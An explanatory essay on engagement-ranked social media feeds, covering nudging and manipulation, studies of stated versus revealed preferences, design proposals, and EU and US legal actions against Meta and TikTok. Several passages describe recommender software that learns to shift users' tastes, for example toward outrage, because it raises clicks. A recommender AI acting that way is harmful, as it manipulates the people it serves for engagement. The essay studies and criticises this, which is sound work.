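Sugden's criticism limits the approval test. If a viewer would be equally content with autoplay on or off, the test gives no answer, and a platform shouldn't claim that its default reflects what the viewer really wants. But the criticism doesn't make every preference arbitrary. According to the summary of his view in *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), Sugden considers self-control problems relatively rare. They appear to be common on social media, since most of the people whom Allcott and colleagues offered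 time limits chose to restrict their own use.

Some of the other tests also work without a theory of true preferences. We can object to a false deadline without knowing whether the shopper prefers the jacket or the money. We can also see that a subscription takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel without knowing how the subscriber feels about it.

### What if the platform created the approval?

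People can also come to approve of what they have got used to, and philosophers call preferences that adjust to circumstances in this way adaptive preferences. For example, a teenager whose friends have all moved their conversations to one app may say that they don't care for meeting in person, when they have had little chance to do it.

A recommender can change preferences more directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that software trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. In an invented example, a varied feed gets five clicks a week from one user. A feed full of political outrage gets only four a week for the first two weeks, but then the user develops a taste for it and clicks seven times a week.

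| | Week 1 | Total after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Varied feed | 5 clicks | 50 clicks |
| Outrage feed | 4 clicks | 2 × 4 + 8 × 7 = 64 clicks |

The software picks the varied feed if it looks one week ahead, but outrage if it looks ten weeks ahead. If the company surveys the user in week ten, the user may sincerely call the feed excellent. Something similar could be true of the people on X who kept following activists the algorithm had introduced them to.

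Judging a nudge by what the user's earlier self would endorse would rule out the outrage feed, but also a music course that taught someone to love jazz they once found unbearable. If only the later self's view counted, almost any nudge that succeeded in changing the user's preferences would pass. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can alter people's preferences, and found that each either risked influence people might not want or was too cautious.

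The best available response is to check whether people still approve when asked from several points of view. A platform could ask them what they want before they use a feature, after months of use, and again after a few weeks without it. It could also tell them how their feed had changed and ask whether they were happy with the process. The jazz student would probably say yes, because they took the course to learn to hear more in the music. The person with the outrage feed might say yes too, but many people would be uneasy to learn that software had made them angrier because angry people click more.

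In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't rely on asking users. They estimated how people's preferences would develop without the recommender's influence and penalised the recommender for shifting those preferences much further than that. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. The comparison is harder to make on a real platform, because people's tastes also respond to their friends, who use the same recommender.

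### Is a helpful nudge still paternalistic?

A platform that set out to serve its users could still treat them like children. It might decide that two hours of videos is enough and make the third hour less interesting without telling them. Users might sleep better, and some would approve if they found out. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Susser and colleagues quote, asks what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate so many of their choices, even if the manipulators are right about what is good for them.

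*Misconceptions about nudges* defends nudges on the grounds that they leave people free to choose and that many of them, such as calorie labels and warnings, help people choose well. This defence works well for a message that tells someone they have been watching for two hours, but poorly for a feed that a platform secretly makes duller, because people can't easily opt out of something they don't know about.

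A platform is responsible for why it orders posts as it does, even though it has to put something first. This answers another common defence, that no feed is neutral and so there is no reason to object to one order rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

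Platforms can avoid much of the paternalism by letting users set the goal. If someone asks for a duller feed after two hours, the platform is carrying out a plan they chose and can change. The encyclopedia discusses a harder case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The friend supports a choice she made freely, and may be right to do so, but an honest way would still have been better. Similarly, an app that invents a maintenance break to enforce a bedtime could have locked itself with the user's agreement instead, which would have been better even if the user chose the bedtime.

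### Can software manipulate without intending to?

The shrunken "Sponsored" label would count as manipulative on all three accounts if a designer had made it small to mislead people. It keeps them from reflecting on what they are clicking, hides an influence, and creates a false belief. But the team in that example did not mean to mislead anyone.

The encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whatever raises engagement. The algorithm could end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep the requirement and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Some philosophers take a position between these two and call the algorithm's effects "manipulation-like".

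Cases involving people suggest that manipulation doesn't require a deliberate plan to mislead. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by wanting a certain result and being reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but the gifts have that effect, and it seems fair to call her behaviour manipulative.

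Michael Klenk extends this idea to technology. He thinks a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons to act. This fits engagement optimisation well, because a team that selects alerts only by how many people open them has no interest in whether those people had a reason to open them. The account may be too broad, since a shop that picks its background music by sales figures would also count as manipulative, but it places responsibility on the people who chose the metric.

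Four of the five tests don't depend on intention. Intention matters more for blame, which can change once the company has evidence of how a design affects users. A team that launches the smallest label may have made an honest mistake. But if user research then shows that people can't tell which results are ads, and the team keeps the label because revenue is up, the company has chosen to mislead them.

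## What happens when a platform is built around what users say they want?

A platform can't tell from clicks alone whether people approve of a nudge, but it can ask them. Their answers are stated preferences, which a company can use to rank posts or choose default settings. A stated preference isn't the same as reflective endorsement, since people may answer a survey quickly, but answering usually takes more thought than tapping. Researchers have checked whether engagement-ranked feeds already show people what they say they want, because asking would add little if they did.

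### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

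People approved of the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they approved of the algorithm's choices less than the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's chronological holdout group had shown that ranking had a much larger effect on use. A company that judged the ranking by use would greatly overestimate how much people preferred it.

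The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, and people felt worse about the other side after reading them. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured tweets that stirred strong feelings of any kind.

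The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Answering questions about 20 tweets is also different from scrolling past them, and some participants may have tired of the questions.

### A feed ranked by approval

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. Each person's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring of their roughly 20 tweets, with ties broken at random.

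Compared with Twitter's own ranking, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. Readers' feelings about the tweets differed in the same way. The new feed was also less partisan and less hostile.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republican attacks on Democrats but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. The new feed didn't significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

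A small adjustment avoided much of this problem. Tweets can easily tie when there are only three possible scores, so Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It doesn't override anyone's answers, but it adds a goal that users hadn't stated, which a company would have to justify separately.

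A real feed could be better than the simulated one because Twitter has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including civil ones from political opponents. These may have been scarce in the simulation, where engagement ranking had chosen half the tweets. A real feed could also be worse, because a platform would have to predict nearly all of its users' answers, whereas the simulation used each person's actual answer about every tweet it ranked. Nobody scrolled through the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on it.

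### The values in the feed

A person's values are another kind of stated preference, and a company could ask about them once instead of post by post. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The study compared each person's values with those in their feed, using a standard list of 19 values such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

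The researchers used a rank correlation to compare people's values with the values expressed in posts. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. The average correlation between people's values and those in posts by accounts they followed was 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. But the correlation between their values and the values that X's ranking favoured among those same posts was −0.15.

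The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. A second study found a similar figure for Democrats and a very slight match for Republicans. People in both parties thought the feed suited their values better than it did, so asking users about a whole feed may overstate how much they approve of it.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with them. Someone who replies to an insult may be arguing with it. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The software could therefore learn to show people posts they argue with, and their replies could lead it to show them more of those posts.

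The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weight on replies. They also had little evidence about individual behaviour, only 961 recorded actions by 149 people, of which fewer than a tenth were likely to be replies.

A mismatch in values doesn't prove that people dislike a post, either. A nurse who values caring above everything may still want to read about burglaries on her street. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) avoids part of this problem because it describes feeds that people configured themselves by choosing which values they wanted to see. The order of posts in those feeds didn't correlate with the order in the engagement-ranked ones.

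### What people click and what they would rather read

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines how 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 chose news. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

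Kim and colleagues screened out four people who didn't have this gap and interviewed only those who did, so the study can't show how common it is.

In the interviews, participants designed a news feed for a fictional person, such as a 21-year-old conservative, from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds favoured reliable sources and contained about as broad a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. This is more encouraging than the one-sided feed in Milli and colleagues' simulation, but the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts. People who design a feed for somebody else may also pick what they think that person ought to read.

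Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained software to predict both answers, then tested it on 6,488 new people. Each person reacted to 42 articles, and the software recommended one of ten others, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random.

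For 2,504 people, the actual and ideal predictions pointed to different articles. One might be about a paternity scandal and the other might offer advice on personal finance. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
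| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19 percent more per month for the service. But they enjoyed their article less, so which kind of recommendation is better depends partly on how much enjoyment should count. The same is true for the exhausted nurse who watches gossip videos after work.

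Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article, including the 60 percent who wouldn't have chosen the ideal one. On a real platform, those people would have scrolled past it. Saying after one article that you would use a service again is also much weaker evidence than coming back to it for a year.

### How a survey answer enters the ranking

Nobody will rate every post, so a company has to stretch a few answers a long way. It shows a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a small random sample of users about some of the posts they see. Engineers train a model on the answers, using information about the post, the reader and the reader's past engagement. The model then predicts how any user would answer about any post, and the software adds the prediction to the value model:

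new score = engagement score + w × P(worth your time)

Here P(worth your time) is the predicted chance of a "yes", and w is the weight the company gives it. In the earlier invented example, a stranger's attack on a politician scored 0.35 and a friend's holiday photo scored 0.25. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent chance that the user would call the attack worth their time, and a 60 percent chance for the photo. If w is 0.1, the attack stays ahead, at 0.38 to 0.31. If w is 0.5, the photo leads, at 0.55 to 0.50. The photo ranks first whenever w is above one third.

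Five of the seven platforms at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe already used survey predictions in this way. Knowing that a platform uses surveys therefore reveals little about its feed unless we also know how much weight it gives those predictions.

Surveys have an advantage over likes and settings because a company can choose a random sample of people to survey. A few very active people produce most likes, and some users report posts just to hurt an opponent. But surveys give the company few answers to learn from, and one platform reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

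A correlation of 0.2 is weak. Suppose people consider half of all posts worth their time, and the model divides the posts into a higher-rated half and a lower-rated half. With that correlation, people would find 60 percent of the posts in the higher-rated half worth their time, and 40 percent in the lower-rated half. The model would often be wrong about a single post, but someone who saw 100 posts from the higher-rated half would get 60 they valued, compared with 50 from a random selection.

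Even weak predictions can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The benefit may be uneven, since several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others. The models also learn partly from past engagement, so they may carry over some of the patterns the survey was meant to correct.

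The wording of the question also affects the answers. Workshop participants often got quite different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found that people rarely give less than four on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell a good post from an excellent one. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

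A company can also choose a question because of the answers it expects. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found one whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. This can be a sensible way to check those measures, but it also lets a company present a decision it had already made as what its users want.

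### Does serving users pay in the long run?

Companies would have a strong reason to follow users' wishes if doing so kept people coming back. The two best-known long-run tests suggest it sometimes does. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's filters for low-quality posts both reduced use at first and increased it later. But these tests used the companies' quality scores, which are only a rough guide to what users want.

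Facebook tested its filters by switching them off for some users, and most of the effect came from the filters that push down clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. The evidence is second-hand, from leaked documents and books by or about people who knew the companies. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how large either later effect was. They also report that several platforms found a link between predicted survey answers and long-term retention, but they know of no clear public evidence for it.

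Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) published figures from a more recent test in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. They worked with a Chinese video platform whose software had treated every click as a sign of interest. Their surveys had found that people often click on something, realise they don't want it and carry on for a while, feeling that they are wasting their time. The researchers therefore changed how the software learned from clicks, so that a click counted as a sign that someone was not interested if they watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did.

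In two groups of 80,000 users, the share of people who returned the next day rose by an average of 0.67 and 0.36 percent over a week, while time on the platform fell by 1.2 and 1.3 percent. A milder version, which counted these clicks as weak interest, also raised average retention in both of its groups. But daily results ranged from a fall of 1.8 percent to a rise of 2.7 percent, so a week is too short to be confident about gains this small. Zou and colleagues didn't ask these users whether they were more satisfied.

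Such tests don't show that a company's interests always match its users'. Clickbait disappoints people within seconds, and after enough disappointments they may stop clicking or leave. But someone who loses sleep to a series of good videos got what the videos promised and may well be back the next evening, in which case the harm to the viewer causes the company no loss.

These tests also measure success by use, so they can't detect when a change helps people by letting them use a platform less. Suppose an app adds a stopping point after 30 minutes, and its delighted users permanently spend 10 percent less time there. The company's records of time spent will show a failure, however long the company waits. When Facebook cut notifications, time spent eventually rose, but the company couldn't have known that in advance. Hiding like counts on Instagram, by contrast, cost Meta revenue.

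Some changes may cost a company very little. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which ranking hostile posts lower on Twitter didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Better measurements may be all a company needs when serving users is cheap or profitable, but when serving them permanently lowers use, the company will learn from those measurements what it stands to lose.

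### Settings that few people change

A platform could avoid much of this guesswork by letting people set their own preferences. Most platforms have buttons such as "see less like this" and settings for blocking words or switching to another feed. Yet at most of the platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few percent of users used any control other than the follow button. In research on Twitter in 2022, between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of the ranked feed. On Facebook, people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

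Low uptake of controls is poor evidence that people are content. Internal Meta documents from 2022, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, described young users who found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of academics and former platform staff, notes that even people who use controls often see little or no change in their feeds. Those people may reasonably stop using the controls.

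Design strongly affects how many people use a platform's controls. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. Defaults matter even more. In Meta's test of hiding like counts on Instagram, only 0.72 percent of people hid them when they had to turn the feature on, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

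People usually cite such figures to show that defaults are powerful, but the figures are also evidence of what users wanted. The other 65 percent apparently took the trouble to bring the counts back, which is good evidence that they wanted them. If the people in the two tests were similar, about a third of users would have kept whichever setting Meta gave them. Sugden's criticism implies that some of that third may have had no settled preference for the company to discover.

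Hiding the counts did little for people's mood, so a company would have little basis for hiding them for everyone as a health measure, but it could still let people hide them if they prefer.

When a few people use controls, they can also improve the feed for others. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked those posts lower. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent. Platforms have to limit how much any one person's clicks count, because some people use these buttons to push down their opponents' posts.

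Some workshop participants thought an AI assistant could make controls easier to use by letting people describe what they want in ordinary words. Someone could ask for fewer diet videos and more posts from their cousins without searching through menus. Others doubted that people who don't use the existing controls would write out a request.

People also seem more willing to accept an obstacle they have chosen. Most of the students who had to react to each post before moving on found this frustrating, while most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept the time limits they had set for themselves.

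### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A platform can also try to help without waiting for people to change their settings. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares a sample of 100,000 people who could receive the reminders with 100,000 who had the usual feed.

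Between one and five in the morning, the software added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores for the first group. The bonus stopped once a person had received one reminder. About 18 percent of the first group got a reminder during the campaign. In the second group, 2 percent got one, because the clips could also reach people through the normal ranking.

Late-night use in the first group rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

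Luo and colleagues think the reminders kept some people watching by giving the ranking system evidence that they liked celebrities. The system had shown these people few celebrity videos, so it had little data on how much they would like them. When they watched a favourite actor urging them to go to bed, it recorded an interest in the actor rather than in going to bed, and then showed them more celebrity entertainment.

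This explanation fits the lasting increase, which a single clip of under 30 seconds would be unlikely to cause by itself. It also fits the researchers' finding that the mix of videos in people's feeds changed. But the increase is surprisingly large for a small intervention, and only a test that kept the responses out of the system's training data could isolate the effect of learning. The researchers didn't measure sleep.

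The company had put a message meant to reduce use inside a system trained to increase it. A bedtime alert that people set in their phone's clock avoids this because the feed gets no data on how they respond. A platform that puts reminders in its feed could exclude responses to them when it retrains the ranking. It should also keep measuring use after the campaign ends, since the number of people who saw the reminder would have made this campaign look like a success.

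### Proposals to measure long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to aim for "long-term user value" and to publish evidence of whether they achieve it. Its separate summary, *Long-Term User Value* (2025), defines this as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the preferences people set directly as the best evidence. Where those don't exist, a company can look at which accounts users follow, survey users, predict their survey answers, or bring a small group of them together to discuss at length what they want. If many people regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it, something is wrong with the design.

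One of the three main proposals in *Better Feeds* is that platforms publish the data and weights behind their rankings, along with the measures they use to judge their product teams. The report suggests grouping the weights into quarters, from least to most influential, because exact numbers are hard to interpret and companies may call them trade secrets. X has since gone further by publishing numerical weights. The measures used to judge teams may reveal more than the weights, because they show what employees have a reason to improve.

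The second proposal is that every platform should offer a choice of feeds, at least one of them designed for long-term value. Minors would get such a feed by default. A company that didn't know what served minors in the long run would have to give them a feed that isn't personalised. That would probably reduce use, so the company would have a commercial reason to find out. Outside the United States, the proposal would make the long-term feed the default for adults too, on the view that there are fewer constitutional obstacles there.

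The third proposal addresses the problem that ordinary A/B tests are short. Each year, a platform would start a new holdout group and keep it on the current design for at least 12 months. It would then compare this group with everyone else on retention, surveys of good and bad experiences, and broader measures such as wellbeing. The holdout group could still receive safety fixes. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check that it hadn't neglected the old version to make the new one look good.

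Such tests would detect the slow fall in satisfaction that ordinary A/B tests miss. But, like Facebook's wellbeing survey, they could miss harm that was already there when the test began, or that spreads between friends in different test groups.

The proposals leave companies considerable freedom to decide what counts as value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would require them to disclose how they measure it, and accepts that some may choose daily active use. A company could then comply while showing only that people keep coming back. Regular surveys by outsiders, which the institute also recommends, would make this harder to hide, particularly if they included questions about what people regretted.

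### A recommender with a second goal

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) proposes building restraint into the recommender itself. The software it describes has two parts with contrasting goals. One part earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses a point when a session goes on too long.

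They tested the design on simulated users who choose actions partly by planning and partly by habit. For each action, such a user calculates:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The user considers only where the action will lead when β (beta) is 1, and only repeats what has been rewarding before when β is 0. The two-selves model describes a similar conflict but leaves out how habits grow stronger with use, which this model includes.

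When both parts of the software pursued engagement, simulated users who found most content addictive usually ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term good. Adding the part that discourages long sessions reduced this, but in the first version many users eventually left the platform. When Livella and colleagues let each part learn from the other's results, more users settled into a balance between short visits and other activities, and the researchers report that engagement didn't suffer.

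Livella and colleagues tested this only in simulation. Their simulated users had no friends and saw no actual posts, and the software could recognise an overlong session because the researchers had defined one in advance. Carroll and colleagues' proposed penalty for shifting people's preferences has also been tested only in simulation. On a real platform, two hours of videos might be a lapse for one person and a planned evening for another, so the part of the system that discourages long sessions would have to distinguish between them. The simplest way would be to let people set their own limit before they start watching.

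## When do courts and regulators treat a design as unlawful?

Few companies will limit their own feeds if doing so reduces use, but a court or regulator can require it. European regulators ask whether a large platform has looked for and reduced the risks in its design, and whether its interface deceives people. American courts mostly ask whether a company was careless, failed to warn of a danger, or treated consumers unfairly. None of the main legal tests depends on whether users would endorse a design on reflection.

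### European duties on risk and deception

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains two of them. Under Article 34, a platform must assess how its design, including its recommender system, could create or worsen risks such as harm to users' wellbeing. Under Article 35, it must reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A regulator can find a breach without identifying anyone the design made ill, because the duties are to assess and reduce risk.

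Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their choices. An alert that falsely implies a friend has posted could break this rule even if it harmed nobody's health. An endless feed of accurate posts might not break it, but could still breach the duty to reduce risk. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out a gap in the ban, which excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

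The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a deceptive design. X was selling the blue tick that Twitter had once used to mark accounts whose owners it had verified.

### The findings against Meta and TikTok

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram breach the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission considers that Meta failed to properly assess the risks of these features and disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night.

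The Commission argues that a constant supply of new posts feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". The Netflix experiment supports the narrower claim that autoplay lengthens sessions. The Commission cites its review of the research and interviews with experts for the claim about the brain, but names no particular study in the press release.

The Commission also found Meta's safeguards too weak. People can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers, and parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to learn them. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last demand is the hardest to check, because Meta could cut the weight on predicted replies and still launch only changes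 that raise time spent.

Meta disagreed with the finding, according to a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis "contestable" and says the announcement is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

A preliminary finding is closer to a formal accusation than to a judgment. Meta can now inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta could challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

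In an earlier case, X was fined 17 months after the preliminary finding. TikTok closed a case in 2024 without a fine by promising to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave people points for watching videos.

TikTok now faces three sets of preliminary findings. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) addressed the same four features as the Meta case. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless". Findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and in November the Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about, for example, sadness or body image.

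The November case shows what "effective" might mean in practice. TikTok tries not to show people long runs of similar videos that could become harmful through repetition. To support its rating of the remaining risk, it reports how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Isola points out that this number doesn't show whether someone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok also counts how many people use its wellbeing tools, but doesn't measure what the tools achieve. The Chinese sleep reminders would have passed that kind of test even though late-night use went up.

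The DSA also applies to shopping platforms. In February 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein over points and similar rewards for activity in its app, according to *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026).

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer law that would cover every business with an online interface, not just platforms. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law came into force.

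The proposal deals with deception more strictly than with compulsive use. It would ban manipulative interfaces in general and blacklist ten dark patterns, including fake notifications and false claims that a product is nearly sold out. For features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, Article 17 would mostly require an off switch. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, this duty would apply to features designed to encourage compulsive use and to those that could foreseeably do so. A company therefore couldn't avoid it by showing that it had chosen the feature through an experiment rather than a designer's decision.

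The proposal would also change what counts as a consumer's decision. Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", a phrase that suggests buying something. Under the proposal, continuing to use a service would count as one, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An hour of scrolling would then fall under consumer law even if the user bought nothing.

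The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Four months earlier, it had asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The two positions are compatible, since a very large platform can pose risks that a small one doesn't. But the choice of default matters a great deal, as Meta's test of hidden like counts showed.

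Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, also fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to resent. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. The figure covers only supporters of action, so it doesn't show what most users want.

A separate proposal from September, the EU KIDS Act, would impose stricter rules for children. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. From 13, children could use a "mini account" through a parent, limited to an hour a day. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first to include "addictive design" in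 the operative text of EU legislation.

### The American claims

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, so plaintiffs have mostly relied on older law about dangerous products and dishonest business. The details vary by state, but the main claims are:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show |
|---|---|
| Negligent design | The company did not take reasonable care, and this was a substantial factor in someone's harm |
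| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn people adequately |
| Unfair practice | The practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to their decisions |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the federal definition of an unfair practice. In its best-known recent case over interface design, Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without clear consent and made it hard to cancel.

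### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. brought the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach a jury. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and argued that their design had made her a compulsive user as a child and contributed to her depression and anxiety. Snapchat and TikTok settled before the trial. Meta argued that her troubles came from a difficult home life.

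The jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or running its platform, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, and whether the company had failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The judge told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other people had posted.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found against both companies. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

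Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the verdict came a day after another jury had found against Meta in New Mexico. The state brought that case under its consumer protection law, and it centred on the sexual exploitation of children and on what Meta had told the public about safety. The penalty was $375 million.

The Los Angeles verdict binds only the parties, so it doesn't make infinite scroll or autoplay illegal. Because the jurors judged each platform as a whole, the verdict doesn't show which features they considered negligent, and a company that wanted to comply would have to guess what to change.

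### Goals for time spent

In Los Angeles, K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set goals of raising time spent on the company's apps by more than 10 percent. A later document listed milestones for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach, and that the later figures were meant to check progress, not to serve as targets. In 2012, YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached four years later.

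Such documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted but much weaker evidence of harm, since a company can also add six minutes a day by making better videos. They matter most in court alongside internal warnings, such as the YouTube document about "prolonged unintentional use". A company will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care if it knows that users don't want to spend some of their time on its platform and still aims for more of that time.

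### The states' case and the $17 billion settlement

A coalition of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children, hiding this from the public and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. Opening arguments took place in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, according to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026). The states announced a settlement eight days later.

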